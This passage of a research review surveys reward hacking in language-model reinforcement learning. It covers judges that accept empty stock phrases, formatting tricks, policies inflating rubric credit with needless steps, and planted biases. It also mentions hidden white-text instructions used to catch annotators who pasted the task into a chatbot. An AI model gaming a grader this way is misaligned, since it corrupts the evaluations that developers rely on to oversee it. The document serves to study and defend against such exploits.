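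Each rubric criterion comes with a list of expected keywords that the judge sees while scoring, so an answer full of the right technical terms might earn credit with little explanation. No criterion has a negative weight, so the judge can only withhold credit when a response gets a criterion wrong. Bhattarai and colleagues write that the reward can penalise unsupported claims, but a false statement about something the criteria don't cover, like the oven advice in the battery example, does not lower the score.

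Longer answers give the policy more chances to satisfy criteria. The Los Alamos software included a length penalty, but the researchers switched it off for the main run and do not report how long the answers became. Some of the rise from 26.1% to 71.7% could therefore come from longer answers, and there is no way to estimate how much.

Goel and colleagues did run into this problem in their early experiments, where plans grew much longer during training. They had expected this because a longer plan is likely to address more rubric items and language-model judges tend to favour length. They therefore limited the final plan to 750 words, not counting any reasoning before it, and subtracted 1 from the reward of any plan that went over. Since the rubric score never exceeds 1, an overlong plan could earn no more than zero. The untrained policy already kept to the format more than 99% of the time,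 so the limit mainly served to stop plans from growing.

A policy can still fill 750 words with details that raise the grader's score. To check for this, Goel and colleagues rescored plans for validation goals with a second judge, Claude, a stronger model whose scores were not used as reward. The two graders' scores rose together until about step 120 of training, after which the training grader's scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect inflated the training grader's scores. The graders disagreed most clearly on cost and effort, where the training grader's scores rose steadily while Claude's fell. For the main machine learning results, the researchers used the policy from step 100, before the overall scores diverged.

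This makes the Los Alamos training curves less reassuring. Training and validation rewards rose together throughout the run, which Bhattarai and colleagues take as evidence that the policy did not merely memorise the training questions. But both curves come from the same judge. At Meta, the training grader's scores also kept rising during over-optimisation, and the problem became visible only in the comparison with Claude.

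Claude helped select the rubric items for the Meta training, and its scores were used to decide when to stop, so it was not fully independent of that training. GPT-5 and Gemini had no part in either. The rubric scores they gave on machine learning goals still rose by 5.1 and 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for Claude, so most of the gain does not depend on Claude's preferences.

The experts' ratings are even better evidence, because they compared the plans before seeing the rubric and were instructed not to change those ratings afterwards. After catching an annotator using a language model in a pilot, Goel and colleagues also hid instructions in white text in the guidelines, so that anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot would get an answer containing a telltale phrase.

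The experts' detailed ratings suggest both a real improvement and a trace of reward hacking. In most comparisons, they favoured the trained plan for meeting the goal's requirements (77.1%), soundness (72.5%) and likely results (73.4%). But they found it clearer to carry out in only 43.7% of comparisons, and more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps, in only 36.4%. This matches Claude's falling efficiency scores. The training grader was probably poor at spotting needless work, and the policy learned to propose more of it. Stopping training at step 100 limited the problem but did not prevent it.

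After comparing the plans, the experts rated the rubric items and considered 84% of them at least likely to be necessary for a good plan. They judged that the trained policy's plans satisfied 79.8% of the items and the untrained policy's plans satisfied 73.8%. The jury's figures were far lower because it was much stricter. When the experts marked an item as satisfied, individual jurors agreed only 22 to 49% of the time. The jury's scores are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for judging how good a plan is.

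No experts compared plans in medicine or the other sciences, so the evidence there comes from the jury alone. On machine learning goals, the jury's majority verdict matched the experts' majority 69% of the time. This corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This level of agreement supports some conclusions about averages over hundreds of goals, but few about any single plan.

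Outside machine learning, the jurors also disagreed with one another. Claude gave the trained plans higher rubric scores on both preprints and medicine, yet chose the untrained plan in about seven out of ten direct comparisons. So a policy can satisfy more rubric items while the same judge finds its plans worse overall. It is hard to say how much this should count against the results, because Claude also agreed with the experts least often, in 50% of cases compared with 75% for GPT-5. The trained policy probably did learn to write better machine learning plans, but the evidence for medicine is weaker, and a small study with medical researchers would add more to it than another jury would.

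### Scores on public tests

Bhattarai and colleagues' best evidence that the policy did more than learn to please its judge comes from four public tests with fixed answers. No language model judges these tests, and none of the questions comes from the Los Alamos documents. GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, MATH has competition problems, and GPQA has difficult four-option science questions. GPQA Diamond is a subset of the main GPQA set, so the last two rows below are not independent confirmations.

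| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.53% | 85.44% | 0.91 | 12 of 1,319 |
| MATH | 50.06% | 52.88% | 2.82 | 141 of 5,000 |
| GPQA Main | 25.22% | 33.93% | 8.71 | 39 of 448 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.24% | 32.32% | 8.08 | 16 of 198 |

Bhattarai and colleagues attribute the larger gains on GPQA to its resemblance to the training questions, which also required careful use of scientific concepts. However, the starting scores on GPQA are suspiciously low. Blind guessing would get about 112 of the 448 main questions right, and the untrained policy got 113. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper introducing the model, reports a GPQA score of 32.8% with step-by-step reasoning. The model card reports 30.4%, apparently without it. According to Meta's evaluation details, both kinds of test used the main set.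 The trained policy scored about one percentage point, or five questions, above Meta's higher figure.

Meta's prompts may differ from those used at Los Alamos, so subtracting one score from the other may not give the true gain. Bhattarai and colleagues used the same prompt, settings and scoring script before and after training, so the rise in score under those conditions is real. But the policy may have improved at giving answers the script could read rather than at science. For example, if the script had failed to find an answer in 23% of the untrained policy's responses, and 32.8% of the rest were correct, as in Meta's results, the overall score would be 25.3%. Guessing on the unanswered questions would then add nearly six points without any new knowledge. This calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. Testing it would require the number of responses the script could not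 read, which the researchers do not report.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most had greatly understated the scores of the untrained models. Correct answer formats, better answer extraction and the recommended sampling settings could produce some of the claimed gains without training. (Shashwat Goel is also the first author of the Meta study.) *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that training can turn abstentions into confident answers, which raises the score on a multiple-choice test that doesn't penalize wrong answers, even if the model is guessing.

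The objection is weaker for GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-8B* page lists 27% for the same model on that subset, so a starting score near chance is not unusual there. But Diamond has only 198 questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4.5 points, so a gain of 8 points is less than two standard errors. The 12 additional correct answers on GSM8K could also easily be due to chance. The gain on MATH is harder to attribute to sampling noise, though Meta's figure for the untrained model is 51.9%, about one point below the trained policy's score.

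Bhattarai and colleagues also didn't report the imitation-trained copy's scores on these tests. Even if the GPQA gain is real, it might have come from practising answers to technical questions in any form. The results on the four tests are consistent with some improvement in reasoning, but they are weak evidence that the hidden rubrics caused it.

### What the hidden rubric added

Goel and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, using a four-billion-parameter policy. For the runs below, the training grader was the 30-billion-parameter model. Claude then scored the plans on validation goals.

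| Training | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating reference plans | 3.4% |
| Full method | 29.7% |
| Full method without the hidden rubric | 20.9% |
| Full method without the general guidelines | 19.8% |
| Full method with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 23.3% |
| Full method without filtering the training goals | 28.8% |

A grader with only the general guidelines produced about half of the full gain, 8.9 of 17.7 points, and the hidden rubric accounts for the rest. Neither produced the full gain alone, perhaps because a plan can easily mention a rubric item such as "include a control experiment" without satisfying it well, and the grader needs the guidelines to check how the plan meets it.

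Imitation raised the Los Alamos score by almost 16 points, but at Meta it left the policy with less than a third of its original score. This was partly because a model had summarised Meta's reference plans from the papers and left out many important details, so even these plans satisfied only 24.1% of rubric items. The policy copied their style, down to the opening word, and began to miss requirements stated in the goal. A comparison between imitation and a hidden rubric therefore depends heavily on the texts that the policy imitates. At Los Alamos, better answers to imitate might have narrowed the gap between 41.8% and 71.7%.

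Removing the penalty for drift raised the score from 23.3% to 29.7%, but it also removed a restraint on reward hacking. Goel and colleagues read the resulting plans and saw more specific detail, fewer unsupported claims, and no obvious hacking. Reading plans is a reasonable check for crude tricks, but it might miss a gradual buildup of plausible but unnecessary steps.

These scores are biased, because a test that uses hidden rubrics will favour a policy trained on hidden rubrics. Goel and colleagues therefore had language models compare whole plans using the experts' criteria. The full method beat training with the general guidelines alone in 63.4% of comparisons, which suggests that the policy learned more from the hidden rubrics than how to satisfy rubrics. However, it won only 16.2% of comparisons on feasibility.

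## Judges that hold the right answer and accept wrong ones

A judge that holds the correct answer still has to decide whether a response matches it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this comparison step as a function:

J(q, a*, o) → {YES, NO}

Here q is the question, a* is the reference answer and o is the policy's response. YES earns a reward of 1 and NO earns 0. The judge makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong response and a false negative when it rejects a right one. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong or empty responses that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. (A judge with a rubric repeats the comparison for each criterion and can go wrong on any of them.)

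A program could compare short answers with the reference, and it would rarely accept a wrong one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. Such checkers have trouble recognizing that answers like "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are equivalent. Letting a small language model re-examine the rejected answers during training raised the policy's average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3.

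Language models tend to err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one comparison on competition mathematics, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Exceptions include one reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

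### How much the reference helps

Kumar and colleagues also varied the material they gave the judge. Giving it only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. But when the judge got a plausible document that wasn't the source, its unfounded complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article.

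A judge without the evidence can also do damage when a model acts on its verdicts. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their responses to instructions using a judge's comments. The responses initially met 84% of the requirements, but only 70% after a round of comments from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. Telling the models to revise without any comments raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving them an accurate list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%. The study tested revision, not reinforcement learning. Most of the numerical predictions that the researchers recorded in advance were wrong, so the measured effects are more useful than the theory behind them.

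Zhou tracked the arithmetic training described earlier with a hidden-anchor audit, in which a program compares the policy's final answers with the answer key, but neither the judge nor the training process ever sees the result. The audit gives the policy's true accuracy, and the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and this accuracy is

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

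The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the second counts correct answers that it rejected. Before training, the policy's accuracy on school arithmetic was 0.209. The judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones, so the gap was

0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507

Before training, the gap between the acceptance rate (0.716) and accuracy (0.209) was 0.507. Training raised the false-positive rate to about 0.91 but barely changed accuracy, and the gap grew to 0.735. The gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, because at worst the judge accepts every wrong answer. A policy that is usually right therefore has little room to inflate its score this way. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, its accuracy was 0.836 and the gap after training was only 0.086.

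Two further experiments suggest that the missing answer is the cause. Rewarding exact matches with the answer key, while keeping the algorithm and data the same, left the gap almost unchanged. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the result. The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, but seeing a proposed answer first usually led it to agree.

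A judge that writes its own answer first can use that answer as a reference. If it accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which is 7% here. A correct hidden reference should lower that limit to zero. The gap formula also applies to grounded judges, since it uses only acceptances and rejections. A judge that compared perfectly would have no gap, but real judges don't always compare the answer with the reference.

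### Accepting responses that contain no answer

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and most were stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had the correct answers but kept accepting these phrases. According to Gupta and Joshi, a single phrase eventually made up 94% of the policy's outputs.

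The researchers then tested ten such responses, some only a space or a punctuation mark, on questions from five collections. None of the ten contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The researchers also used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary responses.

| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary responses | Average acceptance of the ten empty responses | Highest acceptance of any one |
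|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet accepted more than four times as many empty responses. Tests of judges usually consist of real attempts at the question, so they don't reveal this weakness. A policy in training can produce responses that no test designer thought to include.

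Bigger judges weren't safer either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good agreement with few false positives, while those with 32 and 72 billion had more. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average false positive rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

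Hiding the question from the judge had a much clearer effect. When Qwen2.5-72B saw only the response and the reference, its average false-positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that can see the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and reports that match instead of checking the response. On a set of general reasoning questions, though, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see those questions to know what an answer means.

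Later results make it doubtful that hiding the question reliably prevents false positives. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a different prompt that also left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsense. The judge accepted one of the same stock phrases on 86% of problems. With the prompt that Zhao and colleagues used, which includes the question, it had accepted that phrase on 4% to 24% of problems, depending on the collection. The problems and verdict format also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, but it does mean that a false-positive rate is specific to a combination of model, prompt and settings. To know how a judge will behave in training, a developer has to test it in the exact setup that will be used there.

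Newer judges have fewer of these weaknesses, but some remain. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns on two models released in 2026. One accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. The other rejected nearly all of the patterns but accepted one, a single symbol, on 84.7% of problems.

### Overriding the reference

A judge can also read a real answer, disagree with the reference and grade by its own opinion. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by replacing the correct reference answers in four question collections with wrong ones. They still instructed the judge to grade against the reference it was given. For each question, the judge graded one response that matched the new reference, which it should have accepted, and one that matched the original, which it should have rejected. People checked every replacement and label.

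The table gives the results for science questions, where the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person or place.

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

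A judge that rejected every response would score 50%, since half of the responses deserve rejection. GPT-4o's errors could therefore be almost all false negatives, and Lee and colleagues did find that judges most often failed by rejecting responses that matched the new reference. But Qwen2.5-72B's score of 35.1% requires false positives as well. Even if it rejected every response that matched the reference, it must have accepted about 30% of the responses that contradicted the reference.

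The judges seem to lose accuracy because the replacement reference conflicts with their own answers. When the researchers used the judge's own wrong answer as the replacement, the loss almost disappeared on the collection they tested, so the judges could follow the procedure when the reference matched their own answers. Replacing the answer with a famous person's name lowered accuracy more than using an obscure person's name. Detailed instructions, worked examples and requests to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

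Random replacements are an extreme test, because they can pair a question about goalkeepers with someone who never played football. GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell to 49.8% with random replacements, but only to 77.1% with plausible wrong answers. Most references in a training set are also correct and unsurprising, so a judge that relies on its own knowledge will usually reach the right verdict on them.

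A judge can accept wrong answers when the reference differs from what it would answer on its own, which is often why a developer supplies a reference. Suppose the test report for an unusual battery shows that the cell kept 35% of its capacity at −20 °C, but the judge's own estimate for such cells is about 60%. If the judge grades by its estimate instead of the report, the policy earns credit for writing the typical figure and loses it for writing the true one, so the judge is no better on that question than one without a reference. GPT-5's results suggest that a strong reasoning model mostly avoids this error, but running one on the thousands of responses in every training step would cost more.

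### A policy that learned formatting instead of facts

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) gives the clearest account of a policy exploiting a judge that held the answers. The exploit arose unintentionally in a study that aimed to teach models when to abstain. The study had 16 training runs, which combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO only on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts. GPT-4o compared each response with the correct answer, using a long grading prompt that OpenAI had written for another test, SimpleQA. The policy never trained on SimpleQA questions, but GPT-4o graded its answers to them during the run to check progress.

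After about 400 steps with nothing unusual, the share of SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o judged correct rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. On HotpotQA it rose from about 30% to about 95%. This did not happen in any of the other 15 runs.

To investigate, Su used a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, and GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the answers correct. The training curves, which are a separate measurement, show roughly 95%, and Su doesn't explain why the two figures are so far apart. All the later tests use the fixed sample, so 31.3% is the figure to compare them with.

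A simple program then checked whether each response contained the reference answer or its main words. Only 6.7% did, slightly fewer than the 8.0% for the untrained model. (The post's opening summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the responses judged correct, but its table shows that it is a share of all responses.) GPT-4o accepted 47 of the 150 responses, and about 40 of those did not contain the answer. Word matching can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, but the other models that Su checked this way showed no comparable discrepancy.

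These counts also give a rough false-positive rate. Of the 140 responses without the reference answer, GPT-4o accepted about 40, or 29%. It accepted about one in 138 from the untrained model. The judge, prompt and questions were the same, so the change came from the responses. An audit of the judge before training would have found almost no false positives.

Random variation in the grading doesn't explain the result either, because GPT-4o consistently made the same mistakes. When it graded the same responses five more times, it accepted 33.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and gave at least 95% of the responses the same grade every time.

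The responses had become longer and much more structured. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section of made-up background information. To test whether this layout was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and lists to the responses without changing their answers, then graded them again.

| Model | Questions | Judged correct before | After reformatting by GPT-4o | After reformatting by a newer model |
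|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the untrained model's score on SimpleQA by 12 to 15 points, about half of the 26-point gap between it and the exploiting policy. The rest of the gap presumably came from details of style that the policy had found and that general reformatting doesn't reproduce. Su argues that the policy had already found the best layout for this judge, so any change would lower its score. That fits three of the four results for this policy, but on SimpleQA, GPT-4o's reformatting raised the policy's score by 10 points.

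The test has a weakness, because the models that reformatted the responses may know some of the answers and could have corrected a response in the process. Running the word-matching program on the reformatted responses would have ruled this out, but Su doesn't report doing so. This doubt doesn't apply to the policy's own responses, because the answers were missing from them.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing. The problem has not returned in many further runs. This is encouraging, but only one run in 16 had the problem to begin with. At that rate, it would take nearly fifty clean runs to make luck an unlikely explanation, and Su doesn't say how many there were.

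### How training finds an error

Many errors in a judge do little harm. Suppose the judge errs at random, with the same error rates for every response. Then the average reward is

average reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × c

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, and c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant FPR, which leaves the right signal at reduced strength. For the language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, the factor is 0.50, so correct responses still have the advantage but training gets only half the signal. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the factor somewhat.)

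Experimental results are mostly consistent with this. In a study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy that started at 4.8% on a mathematics test reached 75.9% when trained without reversed rewards, and 72.0% when the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed. Some models tolerate much less noise, and one collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed.

An error is far more dangerous when it depends on something the policy can control. In arithmetic tasks that Egashira and colleagues designed, wrongly rewarding every response that contained a certain keyword reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the error occurred only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the policy's ability to find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

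This helps explain why, in experiments by Huang and colleagues, a policy exploited the more accurate of two judges but not the other. Fine-tuning a small judge to compare mathematical answers raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable. A policy trained with the fine-tuned judge began to exploit it after about 450 steps by writing single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. A policy trained with the original judge did not, even though that judge also accepted such responses in separate tests.

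Lyu and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

This is the expected number of rewards per step for the pattern at the start of training. Their policy wrote 256 responses per step, eight for each of 32 problems. The table shows two of their runs, with the same judge but different starting policies.

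| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Rewarded responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims authority for an unstated answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| A | Claims a proof without giving one | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| B | Claims a proof without giving one | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| B | Imitates a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

For the top row, the calculation is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. The product of how often the policy writes an exploit and how often the judge accepts it predicts which exploit came first in both runs, but neither rate does so alone. In run A, the policy first exploited the claim of authority, although the judge accepted the empty proof more often. In run B, it first exploited the empty proof, although it had written the imitation system message more often.

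What each reward is worth depends on how difficult the problem is. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

| Accepted responses in the group | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.47 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.62 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.94 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.54 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 |

On a hard problem, the other seven responses are often honest attempts that failed. An empty response that gets past the judge is then the only one rewarded, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly and makes the honest attempts less likely. On an easy problem, many other responses are also rewarded, so the algorithm reinforces the empty one much less. In the first ten steps of the experiments, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61 to 67% of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit was reinforced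 about 2.6 times as strongly on the hard problems.

To test exposure as a predictor, Lyu and colleagues needed a policy that produced exploits often enough, but only 19 of their original policy's 174,760 responses fit any of the 14 patterns. They therefore took a small set of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with responses that fit the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on this set, varying how often each pattern appeared. They measured each pattern's exposure before reinforcement learning began.

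The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps, with seven judges. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and each time the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of the 12, and the pattern that the policy produced most often was exploited first in 2. All 12 runs used hard problems. The policy did not exploit the judge in any of the 12 runs on easy problems, or in three runs where it had not learned the patterns beforehand.

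In six more runs, including A and B, the policies had learned only two patterns, chosen so that the prediction based on exposure differed from one of the simpler predictions. The exposure-based prediction was correct in all six. In another four runs, a rule blocked one of the patterns, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them.

The researchers also tested the two judges from the puzzle. The fine-tuned judge accepted one pattern on 63% of problems and another on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original judge. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate at comparing real answers but worse at rejecting empty ones, so its higher accuracy did not prevent the policy from exploiting it.

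The experiments are small. Lyu and colleagues trained one policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the 12 successful predictions come from only three fine-tuned starting points. In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would introduce by accident. The six two-pattern runs were more realistic, with a share of 3 to 3.8%. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later.

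Exposure also can be calculated only for known patterns. A larger policy may find an unknown one, and a longer run gives rare patterns more time to spread. The exploits that Huang and colleagues and Su saw without planting them appeared after 400 steps or more, and the runs here ended before that.

### Biases added on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which biases a judge has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known one. Their system, CHERRL, scores each response with an ordinary rubric judge and then adds a bonus of 0.5 if a second model detects a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, praise for the response itself, or a particular format. They train on the total and track the rubric score separately. The rubric judge may have biases of its own, but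 any difference between the two scores comes from the added bias.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
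| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses early in training. A value above 1 means good responses had it more often. Within each task, the lower the ratio, the later exploitation began. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature spreads along with good responses if it tends to accompany them, but is held back by the lower scores of poor responses if it accompanies those instead. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, and the starting points are approximate. For the format bias on instructions, for example, the start ranges from step 301 to step 443 under other reasonable definitions.

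The two biases the policy never exploited were the blessings bias in instruction following and the format bias in health question answering. The researchers think these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to come across them, which fits the idea that a policy must be exposed to a feature before it learns to exploit it.

Exploits that are harder to produce seem to spread more slowly after the policy finds them. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B included the words, blessings or self-praise at least 95% of the time, but it produced the format only 66% of the time. The format exploit also spread more slowly than the others, even when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

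The damage also varied. With no added bias, training raised the policy's score on a separate test of instruction following from 31.7 to 33.3, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. On the health test, training without a bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A policy that learned to use the favoured words still reached 44.4 on that test, so a policy can exploit a judge and improve at the task in the same run.

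## Rubrics that reward what is present and miss what is wrong

A judge using a rubric with thirty criteria can mistakenly award credit on each one, and even a perfect judge can't make up for criteria the rubric lacks. Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI separate these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They rescored responses with better judges to find the training judge's errors, then had the better judges work without the rubric to see whether the responses had improved at all.

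The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, as the policy on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The hidden reference consisted only of the rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. The better judges were a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were not used as reward.

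### Credit that the panel rejects

When the reward rises, the policy may be learning, exploiting the judge, or both. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues checked 300 test prompts every 25 training steps and picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

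exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits all three battery criteria, which have weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the whole panel rejects the second. The exploitation rate is then 0.7 / 2.0, or 35%. If only two panel members had rejected it, the rate would be zero, so the measure tends to underestimate exploitation.

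| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even the first exploitation rate in medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 39%, is far above the 10.3% of criteria that it wrongly credited before training. The 10.3% is a share of all criteria, most of which the untrained policy failed to meet. The exploitation rate is a share of only the criteria that have just gained credit, which can happen because the judge made a mistake.

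The rate can rise even if the policy collects false credit at a constant pace, because when real learning slows, the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit. The panel's scores suggest that slower learning partly explains the rise. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising.

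Scores on HealthBench, the physicians' test, followed the same course. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. A signal computed from the policy's own token probabilities also peaked at about the same time as the panel's reward. Using a larger policy didn't help, since with 14 or 32 billion parameters and the weak judge, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

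### How judges misread a criterion

To find out what the judges were getting wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the error in each of 53,447 cases and a smaller model sort the descriptions. The errors fell into three groups of similar size. One criterion in the medical data asks a response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge could wrongly credit it in any of these ways:

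- **Accepting part of a criterion (36.0% of cases).** The response compares the two volumes but doesn't mention dilution.
- **Treating something unsaid as said (34.6%).** The response says only that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the reason.
- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** The response says that total blood volume rises, which is a different claim on the same topic.

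The grading prompt allowed credit only if the response met every part of a criterion, yet the most common specific error was still overlooking a required part. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. A better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. One model sorted all the cases by error type, so some of the similarity could come from its sorting.

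*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a case where the judge credited the policy with asking a question it never asked. A patient wanted to know how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the policy to ask where the patient lived. The policy wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

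To measure how strongly credit depends on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion asked for. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and left the required content in place, the two judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit. Deleting the required content therefore reduced GPT-4o-mini's credit by only 11 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some responses, but that would explain retention this high only if it happened very often.

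### The same judges without the rubric

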